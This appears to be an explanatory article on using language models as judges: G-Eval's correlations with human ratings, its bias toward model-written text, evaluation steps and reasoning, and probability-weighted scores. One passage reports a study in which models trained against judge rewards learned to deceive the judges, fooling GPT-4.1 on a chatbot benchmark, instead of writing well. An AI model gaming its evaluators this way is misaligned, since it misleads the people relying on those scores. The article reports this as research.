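Six summaries make 15 pairs. The whole-number scores tie ten of them and put four of the other five in the right order. τ-b divides the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of incorrectly ordered pairs by the square root of 5 × 15, or about 8.7, which gives (4 − 1)/8.7 = 0.35. The weighted scores order all 15 pairs, ten of them correctly, which gives (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. τ-b falls even though the weighted scores order more pairs correctly, because the newly ordered pairs are right less often than the five that were already ordered. Dividing by 15 in both cases would give a rise from 0.20 to 0.33.

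Spearman's ρ rises from 0.39 to 0.49 in this example. It gives tied summaries the average of the ranks they share, so five of the six have the same rank under whole-number scoring, and differences among them cannot raise the correlation. ρ also compensates less for ties than τ-b does. A Kendall correlation for a judge with many ties is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers state which version they used, and Liu and colleagues don't state theirs.

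### G-Eval's preference for model-written summaries

SummEval's 16 summarising programs all predate GPT-3.5, so a good correlation there does not show how a judge treats more fluent model-written text. Liu and colleagues tested this on a separate set of news summaries, some by freelance writers and some by GPT-3.5. People had already compared the two kinds, and Liu and colleagues grouped the comparisons by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or found the two equally good.

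G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the human summaries. The chart of the results runs only from 3.75 to 4.00, so the differences can't be much more than a quarter of a point. But even a small constant difference is enough to reverse the result of a comparison between a person and a model.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to compare, even for people. The raters in the original study barely agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. The other is that a model may use the same criteria to write summaries and to judge them, which would favour summaries written by similar models.

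Low agreement among the raters can explain why G-Eval's scores don't follow their preferences, but not why the scores are always higher for GPT-3.5's summaries. It also makes the result weaker evidence of bias. If the raters chose almost at random, many of the human summaries they preferred may have been no better than GPT-3.5's. A clearer test would use only pairs on which many raters agree. It would also need judges from unrelated model families, because GPT-4 was judging GPT-3.5's writing rather than its own, and Liu and colleagues assumed that the two models behave similarly.

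G-Eval warns most strongly about using its scores in training. If developers reward a model for high G-Eval scores, the model may learn to write summaries that meet the judge's criteria at the expense of what readers want, and any bias toward model-written text would reinforce itself.

### Reruns with other models

Microsoft later reran the SummEval test with a June 2023 version of GPT-4, using prompts it had reworded to suit texts other than news and an improved program for reading the scores. Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, ran G-Eval on their own machine with two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Their Spearman correlations, beside the published ones from 2023, were:

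| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original prompts | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 (8k), reworded prompts | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 (32k), reworded prompts | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

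Microsoft's guide reports an average of 0.516, slightly lower than either set of original figures would give, though it presents this as a match for the original 0.514. Coherence and relevance fell by more, 0.07 and 0.06 respectively. The original results it cites are the preprint's figures from May, before the June 2023 model existed, but the guide attributes them to that model too. Both the prompts and the model therefore changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

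The two GPT-4 variants in Microsoft's test differ in context length (8,000 or 32,000 tokens). With the same prompts, their averages differ by 0.020, more than the 0.016 that the published ablation attributes to the generated steps. This is a good reason not to give much weight to an effect of that size.

Gemma's results are about as good as GPT-4's from 2023, except on fluency. Qwen did worse than Gemma on every criterion, despite having more than twice as many parameters. Herserant and Guigue report that Gemma fell 0.45 short of earlier work on fluency, but the reference values they used for G-Eval appear to be UniEval's. The fluency result is still poor, and it lowers G-Eval's average with Gemma to slightly below the 0.43 they measured for UniEval. UniEval also took five minutes to score the dataset on their machine, while G-Eval took more than four hours with Gemma and almost 18 with Qwen.

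In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) also found poor agreement between judges and experts on fluency. They scored SummEval summaries in G-Eval's format with Gemma 3 27B and the newer Qwen 3.5 27B, but wrote their own rubric and, unlike G-Eval, rounded each weighted score to a whole number. On 320 summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between judge and experts was 0.48 to 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance, but for fluency it was −0.42 with Gemma and −0.11 with Qwen.

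A negative alpha can mean that the judge ranks summaries backwards, but it can also arise when the judge consistently scores lower than the experts, especially if the experts give nearly every summary a high mark. Haldar and colleagues suspect their own rubric, which requires a summary to have no formatting problems. SummEval's summaries are all in lower case, so a judge that follows the rubric could mark down every one for something the experts ignored. When they trained a simple classifier on a few dozen features of each model's internal activity, its alpha with the experts' fluency ratings was 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. The models therefore held information about fluency that their scores did not reflect, although some of the classifier's accuracy might have come from recognising which program wrote a summary.

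Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a problem with using the original prompts on seven smaller open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompt's final colon has no space after it. Across four criteria and 1,600 summaries, none of the seven models ever had a permitted score as its most probable next token. When Qwen3-4B scored coherence, the digits 1 to 5 typically had a combined probability of about 0.001%, because the model would write a space first. A program that reads only those digits and rescales their probabilities still returns a normal-looking score.

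Some of those scores were still useful. Their Spearman correlations with human ratings ranged from −0.06 to 0.63, depending on the model and the criterion. When Guo and colleagues added the missing space and recalculated the scores, 19 of the 28 correlations rose, by up to 0.22, and the other nine fell, by up to 0.08.

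## Whether evaluation steps and reasoning improve the score

In G-Eval's own tests, the generated evaluation steps raised the average correlation by only 0.016. Other researchers have since tried the steps with different judges and have also had judges reason about each text, which G-Eval's score-only form does not allow.

Papers on judges use "chain of thought" for three different things. The first is G-Eval's evaluation steps, which a model writes once per criterion. The second is the few sentences a judge writes to explain its score for one summary or reply. The third is the internal reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their developers trained them to do this largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Some companies hide this reasoning from users, and hybrid models such as Qwen3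 let the user switch it on or off.

A language model writes from left to right, so its score can depend only on the text before it. Generated steps and internal reasoning always come before the score, while an explanation can come before or after it.

### Generated steps

Chiang and Lee tested the evaluation steps in 2023 with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. As in G-Eval, the model answered with only a score, and they sampled 20 answers per text. On SummEval, adding the steps raised the Pearson correlation with human ratings from 0.344 to 0.450 for coherence, from 0.328 to 0.370 for consistency and from 0.353 to 0.403 for relevance, but lowered it from 0.361 to 0.319 for fluency. All four changes were statistically significant. On Topical-Chat, the steps made no significant difference for naturalness, coherence or engagingness, but lowered the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to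 0.311.

The three steps for fluency were to read the summary, rate its fluency from 1 to 5 and give the rating. They add nothing to the criterion, yet including them apparently changed a correlation by 0.04. Some of the gains on other criteria may also come from the extra text in the prompt rather than from what the steps say.

Both losses also depend on how the correlation is calculated. The figures above pool all the texts in a dataset. Among summaries of the same article, Kendall's τ for fluency was higher with the steps than without them (0.203 against 0.177). Among replies to the same conversation, Pearson's r for groundedness was also higher with the steps (0.685 against 0.666), though Kendall's τ was slightly lower. The steps may have made scores less comparable between articles or conversations without much harming the ranking within each one.

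With a fuller rubric, the steps made almost no difference. In *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced AutoCalibrate, in which GPT-4 drafts and revises scoring criteria using human-scored examples. They then added G-Eval-style steps to the finished criteria. The average Spearman correlation on SummEval was 0.523 both with and without the steps, and no single criterion changed by more than 0.005. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the steps mainly clarify the rubric. They argue that judging a text, unlike a mathematical proof, is not a strict chain of reasoning, so steps add little once the criteria are detailed. That fits Chiang and Lee's observation that the steps often paraphrase the criterion. However, the two experiments used different judges as well as different criteria, and GPT-4 may have needed less guidance than ChatGPT.

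*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which judges wrote their own rubrics. The experiment tested the judges' consistency, not their agreement with humans. It measured how often a judge's preference between two answers changed when the answers were swapped, and how many verdicts would have to change for its preferences among six answers to form a consistent ranking. Self-written rubrics reduced the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%, while deeper reasoning brought only a minor improvement.

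### Explanations before and after the score

Chiang and Lee also varied the end of the prompt. In one version, they replaced the score-only form with an open question, such as how coherent the summary is and how well its sentences fit together. In another, they asked for a score followed by an explanation, and in a third, for a concise analysis followed by a score.

| Pearson's r on SummEval, ChatGPT | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
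|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, with generated steps (G-Eval) | 0.450 | 0.370 | 0.319 | 0.403 |
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Free answer to a question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

The last three prompts have no generated steps, so the plain score-only prompt is the right comparison for them. Analysing the summary before scoring it raised the correlation for coherence by 0.291 over that prompt and by 0.185 over G-Eval.

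The open-ended question is the most surprising case because ChatGPT still mostly answered it with a single number. Chiang and Lee conclude that what a judge is allowed to write matters more than what it actually writes. But the question also restates the criterion in everyday words, which could explain some of the improvement.

When ChatGPT gives the score before the explanation, the explanation cannot improve the score. But the request for an explanation is already in the prompt and can change the probabilities of the scores. Chiang and Lee suggest, but did not test, that this request makes ChatGPT favour scores that are easy to justify, and that scores close to the human ones are easier to justify.

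Letting the judge give more than a score may be enough to improve the correlations. For consistency and fluency, the open question did at least as well as the request for a score and an explanation, so asking for an explanation seems to have added nothing. For coherence and relevance, asking for one gave correlations 0.097 and 0.185 higher than the open question did.

If the promise of an explanation is what helps, the judge hardly needs to write it. AutoCalibrate's prompt for summaries asks for a score and then the reasons, but the program stops GPT-4 after 20 tokens. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a similar saving in tokens with the open model OLMo 2 32B, which graded hundreds of thousands of text continuations. The original prompts asked for an explanation first. Asking for the score first improved agreement with human annotations and cut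 each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10.

Chiang and Lee compared asking for an analysis before the score with asking for an explanation after it. They found neither clearly better and advised users always to ask for one or the other. On Topical-Chat, asking for an explanation after the score raised the correlation for groundedness from 0.358 to 0.580, but for engagingness only from 0.557 to 0.567. Adding generated steps to that prompt raised the correlation for three qualities but lowered it to 0.555 for groundedness. The analysis-first results for this dataset are less certain because the same row of figures appears in two tables that are supposed to use different ways of calculating Pearson's r, and every other row differs between the tables.

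### Changes of temperature and persona

Chiang and Lee repeated the SummEval test at lower temperatures, and with a persona at the start of the prompt. One persona was a careful professional who is paid to evaluate texts, and the other was a helpful, polite and honest AI assistant. Averaged over the four criteria, the Pearson correlations were:

| Setting | G-Eval | Score, then explanation | Analysis, then score |
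|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no persona | 0.386 | 0.498 | 0.523 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.318 | 0.473 | 0.472 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.293 | 0.485 | 0.446 |
| Paid evaluator persona | 0.292 | 0.473 | 0.497 |
| AI assistant persona | 0.278 | 0.486 | 0.493 |

G-Eval's correlation fell by about a quarter at temperature 0.3 and with either persona. Both prompts that ask for an explanation had much higher correlations than G-Eval in every setting, and the personas lowered them only slightly. The score-first version was more stable across temperatures than the analysis-first version, though Chiang and Lee describe both as stable. When the temperature dropped from 1 to 0.3, the analysis-first version's average correlation fell by 0.077, not much less than G-Eval's 0.093, and its correlation for relevance fell from 0.444 to 0.319.

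Every row but the first uses five answers per text instead of 20, which may explain some of the losses. The score-first results with the paid evaluator persona are identical to those at temperature 0.7 on all four criteria, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

These results are good evidence against score-only prompts for ChatGPT as it was in 2023. They do not show how much a judge gains from reasoning at length, because ChatGPT's analyses were short.

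### Reasoning models on summaries and translations

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita et al., 2025) compares reasoning models with similar models that lack built-in reasoning, using G-Eval's prompts for both. Two of the reasoning models were smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. The table lists each reasoning model just before its counterpart.

| Kendall's τ on SummEval | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
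|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.381 | 0.565 | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.351 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.462 | 0.331 | 0.356 | 0.446 | 0.399 |
| R1 Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 0.293 | 0.540 | 0.281 | 0.304 | 0.355 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.372 | 0.449 | 0.348 | 0.404 | 0.393 |
| R1 Llama 70B (reasoning) | 0.380 | 0.228 | 0.330 | 0.322 | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.487 | 0.293 | 0.284 | 0.437 | 0.375 |
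| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 0.482 | 0.242 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.337 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.346 |

In all four pairs, the reasoning model had the lower average and did worse on relevance. R1 was much better than V3 at judging factual consistency, which makes sense because the judge can check each claim against the article. R1 Qwen 32B was also better at this than its counterpart, but R1 Llama 70B and o3-mini were worse than theirs.

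These pairs differ in more than reasoning. R1 is V3 with further training, which may have changed its judgement in other ways. OpenAI has not published the sizes of o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, so Larionov and colleagues had to assume they are comparable.

Comparing o3-mini's effort settings is a cleaner test because the model stays the same. Going from low to high effort raised the average on summaries only from 0.335 to 0.337. It helped more on translations, where the Pearson correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 to 0.577 for English to German and from 0.491 to 0.568 for Chinese to English. The translation prompt asks the judge to find individual errors and rate how serious each one is, which may require more reasoning than answering a general question about relevance.

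Longer reasoning is only a weak sign of a more accurate score. Across the reasoning models, the correlation between the number of reasoning tokens and the size of the judge's error was never stronger than −0.16. On translations, o3-mini at high effort tended to write more reasoning when it gave a low score, with a correlation of −0.47 between reasoning tokens and score.

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models also "overthink" easy translations. In their tests, the judge marked errors, and a program deducted 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one and usually 1 for a minor one. They then trained the models on synthetic examples of how a human rater would work through this rubric. The training cut reasoning about 35-fold and improved agreement with human experts. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled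 from R1, the gain was 8.7 percentage points on a combined measure of agreement. Most of the original models' reasoning evidently did not improve the score.

Training also helped in *JudgeLRM* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to teach small models to reason about judgements. The paper reports that these models outperformed DeepSeek-R1. Skill at solving problems may therefore carry over only partly to judging, and training on judging can make up some of the difference.

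### Mathematics, code, safety and knowledge

Reasoning helps most when the judge has to check whether an answer is right. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Each judge chose between two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better, and saw every pair in both orders. The accuracy of the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, was:

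| Qwen3-4B, % correct | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Reasoning off, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Reasoning on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

In the results Jayarao and colleagues report, the gain for maths and code is slightly larger than the gain for difficult chat with this model, and clearly larger with the two smaller models, although they write that difficult chat consistently shows the largest gain. Scores for ordinary chat were already high, so they had little room to improve.

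On safety, a rubric helped more than reasoning. The rubrics describe what a proper refusal looks like and penalise refusals of harmless requests. A judge can't infer such a policy just by reasoning longer about the two answers. The advantage did not extend to the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), which scored below 50% on safety whether or not it had a rubric or used reasoning.

Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. When the order of the answers changed, the judge kept its verdict 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without it. When another model had padded the worse answer, reasoning raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5%.

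Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, compared Qwen3's reasoning and non-reasoning modes on three benchmarks, using models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reasoning again helped most in maths and code. On safety and factual knowledge the gains were small, and sometimes reasoning lowered accuracy. The prompt asked for a short explanation even with reasoning off, so the experiment compares long reasoning with a short explanation rather than a verdict alone.

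One of their examples shows how reasoning helps. The judges compare two answers to the question of how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The correct count is 8, because there are seven multiples of 7 in that range and 49 contributes an extra factor. The judge without reasoning chose the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that explanation gave the wrong number of factors of 7 in 49. The reasoning judge did the calculation and chose correctly.

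In another example, a multiple-choice question about a medical test of the sense of vibration, only the judge without reasoning was right this time. The reasoning judge chose the wrong option and marked down the better answer for disagreeing. Zhang and colleagues say the judge brings in irrelevant considerations in such failures, but this one also looks like a gap in knowledge, which more reasoning cannot fill. The judge without reasoning may have been right partly by luck, since it again favoured the more detailed answer.

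Zhang and colleagues also found that choosing the better mode helped larger judges less, because they were already more accurate without reasoning. The effect may therefore be smaller for today's strongest models than for these small ones, at least on comparisons of the same difficulty.

### The cost of reasoning

Estimates of how much computation reasoning adds depend on what researchers count. Jayarao and colleagues estimate that the 4-billion-parameter model uses 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation with reasoning as without it. Zhang and colleagues counted tokens, and for the same model the ratio ranged from 3.4 on a safety dataset to 11.2 on a set of general instructions. The first estimate apparently includes reading the prompt, which both modes must do. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised computation about eightfold but improved accuracy less than half as much as reasoning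 did.

A cheaper approach is to use reasoning only where it is likely to change the verdict for the better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, on tens of thousands of comparisons that a judge had made in both modes. From numerical representations of the question and the two answers, the router decides which mode to use. Its training maximises accuracy while keeping the average cost within a budget. In simplified form, it switches reasoning on when

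expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

The value λ is the penalty for each unit of computation, and training raises it when the budget is tight. Suppose λ is 0.03 and a verdict takes 1 unit without reasoning and 5 units with it. The 4 extra units add a penalty of 0.12, so reasoning is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct verdict by more than 12 percentage points.

On comparisons like those in its training data, the router matched or exceeded the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the computation. New kinds of comparison are harder because both the benefit of reasoning and the computation it requires may change. The full method therefore gives extra weight during training to cases where the router does badly, and can do the same for cases that require a lot of computation. Asking the judge whether it needed to reason did not work, because Qwen3-4B answered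 yes to nearly everything and so used almost the same amount of computation as with constant reasoning.

Reasoning has another cost for users of G-Eval: it can narrow the score distribution, leaving less information for the probability-weighted score to use.

### Reasoning judges in training

Whether a judge reasons before scoring matters more when its scores train another model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 0 to 9. Before this training, reasoning generally improved a judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which often skipped its reasoning even with reasoning mode on. After training, the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges was much smaller.

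The judges then provided the rewards for training other models, and the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges became large again. Models trained with non-reasoning judges got rising scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Giving the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not solve the problem. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very well with gpt-oss-120b, and their scores were higher when the judge reasoned for longer. Testing agreement on a fixed set of texts had done little to predict this difference.

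When Liu, Yu and colleagues read the high-scoring outputs, they found that the models had learned to deceive model judges rather than to write well. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a popular chatbot benchmark. On that benchmark, a model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because gpt-oss-120b stood in for human raters throughout, the high scores it gave showed only that the reasoning judges had learned to score as it did, including its mistakes.

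## Reading a score from the judge's probabilities

Ranking texts by their score distributions requires reducing each distribution to a single number. G-Eval uses the mean, while many judging programs keep the most likely score. The same texts can rank differently depending on the method, as four invented distributions on a scale of 1 to 5 show.

| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
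| Probability of a 2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of a 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Probability of a 4 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Probability of a 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Most likely score | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.40 |
| Risk-averse mean | 3.68 | 3.23 | 3.31 | 4.09 |

Replies A, B and D have the same most likely score, and C's is one point lower. Moving just 0.03 of C's probability from 3 to 4 would close this gap but raise C's mean only to 3.88. All four replies have the same median, which is the score at which the running total of probability reaches one half.

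The mean separates C and D from the rest but leaves A and B tied, although B has a 15% chance of a 2. A risk-averse mean breaks this tie by subtracting a penalty for scores below the mean, μ:

risk-averse mean = μ − √(sum of p(s) × (μ − s)² over all scores s below μ)

For B, only the score of 2 is below the mean, so the penalty is √(0.15 × 2²) = 0.77. This puts B below C as well as A. The change is an improvement only if a small probability of a low score tends to mean the reply has a real fault.

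### The mean against the most likely score

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these methods on pairs of answers with a known human preference. It used 2,985 pairs from RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges were GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model specialised in evaluation. A judge earned one point for choosing the answer humans preferred, half a point for a tie and nothing for choosing the other answer.

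Each judge used three formats: scoring the two answers separately from 1 to 9, scoring both in one request, and naming the better one. It used each format with and without writing a short explanation first. With RewardBench's four categories and MT-Bench counted separately, there were 120 cases, and the mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of them.

When the judges scored answers separately and without an explanation, the results were:

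| Accuracy, % | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 84.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| Median | 84.6 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
| Mean, rounded to a whole number | 85.2 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 81.5 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 81.4 |

Almost all of the mean's advantage over the most likely score comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie already earns half a point, breaking them adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, ties made up 35% of pairs and the mean was right in 69% of them, which accounts for 6.7 points of a 7.1-point gain. Rounding the mean loses most of this gain. On a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's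 most likely scores tied even more often, for 20% of pairs.

The risk-averse mean added at most 0.6 points in these four tests and lost 0.1 in one. This is weak evidence that the extra step helps, though both judges improved slightly on RewardBench.

Breaking ties can also lower accuracy. A tie earns half a point, which the judge loses if the mean favors the wrong answer. Many of the cases where the mean did worse were on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, where the small judges often did no better than chance. When Mistral wrote an explanation before naming the better answer, its accuracy on these questions fell from 51.0% with the most likely verdict to 39.3% with the mean.

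In pairwise judging, the probabilities also help when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Suppose a judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The most likely verdict is A in the first order and B in the second, so the two cancel out, but the average probability of 0.65 favours A. When Llama could also declare a tie, combining its two most likely verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the probabilities before choosing the most likely verdict gave 73.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the strength of a preference is informative even when the judge is inconsistent.

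*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) describes a much larger test, in which GPT-4o-mini scored 96,800 journal articles from 1 to 4 using only their titles and abstracts. The articles came from the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, Britain's national assessment of university research. The assessors' scores for individual articles no longer exist, so Thelwall and Yang compared the model's scores with the assessors' average for each department.

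The probability-weighted score correlated better with those averages than the most likely score from the same short request did. It also correlated slightly better than the score from a request that let the model discuss the article first. The short request's most likely score correlated less well than the score after discussion, so the weighting more than made up for the missing discussion. The probability-weighted score was the best method in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles, but in only three of the ten arts and humanities fields.

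Thelwall and Yang also tried asking the model to state a percentage for each score, which requires no access to its internal probabilities. This did much worse. In the health and life sciences, more than half of the replies gave the same four figures: 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. When asked for a score on those same articles, the model gave a 3 more than 90% of the time. The stated percentages were evidently a habit of phrasing and are a poor guide to the distribution.

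### How reasoning narrows the distribution

Whether an explanation before the score helped in Wang and colleagues' tests depended on how they read the score. These are the figures for answers scored separately:

| Accuracy, % | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
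| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 81.9 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 74.9 | 71.9 | 78.7 | 81.5 |

Dropping the explanation lowered accuracy in three of the four rows when the most likely score was used, but raised it in three when the mean was used. Across all four judges and both scoring formats, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. On RewardBench with separate scoring, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the most likely score.

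GPT-4o contributed little to that average. It gained 0.6 points, and with separate scoring it did worse without an explanation on ordinary chat, safety and MT-Bench. The evidence against reasoning therefore comes mainly from small models from 2024. Missing or invalid scores may also have lowered these models' results when they gave explanations, because Wang and colleagues recorded a 1, the lowest score, whenever a program could not find a valid one. Such failures were less likely without an explanation, since the researchers started the small models' answers so that a score had to come next.

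GPT-4o's score distributions also narrow clearly when it writes an explanation. On RewardBench, their standard deviation averaged 0.82 points on the 1-to-9 scale without an explanation and 0.31 with one. Llama's average fell from 0.81 to 0.48. Weighting can add less when the distributions are this narrow.

The small models still needed to write an explanation when naming the better answer. Without one, Llama's accuracy with the mean fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench and from 80.0% to 76.5% on MT-Bench. Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, far below chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers is harder for a judge, so a weak judge gains more from reasoning than it loses from the reduced detail in its probabilities. Having the judge score both answers in one request avoided most of the problem. Prometheus reached 80.9% that way without an explanation.

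When GPT-4o named the better answer without giving an explanation, its accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. It ranked whole lists of answers on MT-Bench more accurately when it did not first compare them in pairs (86.8%) than when it did (83.7%).

These findings may differ from the Qwen3 results, where reasoning greatly improved accuracy on maths and code, because Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length and the judges here wrote only a brief explanation. A judge that works through a sum and finds that an answer is wrong should be more certain afterwards, so a narrower distribution isn't always a problem. It becomes one when several assessments are reasonable and the judge settles on one of them.

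### Why the last token hides the uncertainty

A judge that reasons first could write many different analyses of the same text. Tong, He and colleagues (2025), in *G-VEval*, a version of G-Eval for image and video captions, set out the consequence. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the possible analyses, the probability of a score s is:

p(s) = p(s | R₁) × p(R₁) + p(s | R₂) × p(R₂) + …

Here p(R₁) is the probability that the judge writes the first analysis, and p(s | R₁) is the probability that it then gives score s. The true mean is therefore an average over all the analyses the judge could write, whereas the probabilities at the final token come from just one of them.

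Suppose a judge has a 0.4 chance of writing a critical analysis of a summary and a 0.6 chance of writing a favourable one. After the critical analysis, it gives a 2 with probability 0.95 and a 3 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 2.05. After the favourable one, it gives a 4 with probability 0.95 and a 3 with probability 0.05, for a mean of 3.95. The true mean is 0.4 × 2.05 + 0.6 × 3.95 = 3.19, but a single run returns either 2.05 or 3.95, with a misleadingly high probability of 0.95 on one score in both cases.

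The total variance of the score in this example is 0.914. Of this, 0.866, or 95%, comes from variation in the analysis the judge writes, and only 0.048 is visible in the probabilities at the last token. Repeating the request at temperature 0 would not reveal the other 0.866, because the judge always writes the same analysis at that setting.

Averaging over several sampled analyses reduces the error. With 20 analyses, the standard error of the average is about 0.21, whether the user averages the 20 final digits or the 20 means computed from the token probabilities. Using token probabilities therefore saves almost no sampling here, though it saves a lot when the judge answers immediately. Wang and colleagues did not average over several explanations, so their results do not show that reasoning is worse than no reasoning when users do.

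Tong and colleagues use a single analysis in G-VEval because, they say, the mean hardly changes from one analysis to another. With GPT-4o scoring captions from 0 to 100, they measured a variance of 0.0144 between runs. If that figure is on the original scale, the standard deviation is 0.12 points, which is negligible. If they first rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, it is 12 points out of 100, enough to reorder many captions. Either way, judges are likely to vary less on a one-line caption than on a long argument, so users need to repeat the measurement on their own texts.

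### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every possible score. For commercial models, access to these probabilities depends on the company, the model and its settings, and has become harder to get with OpenAI's strongest models.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide, don't. Developers therefore can't calculate G-Eval scores directly from these two models' token probabilities. They also can't set the temperature for sampling repeated answers from them.

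The rule is older than GPT-6, since OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the same restriction for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It also lists the original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano as returning an error at any setting. Permitted requests have sometimes failed too. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could get the probability of the token the model chose but often met a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. The chosen token's probability is not enough, because if a 3 has probability 0.6, the other 0.4 could be on a 2 or a 4. Another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports empty results when the developer also required the answer to follow a fixed data format, as many judging programs do.

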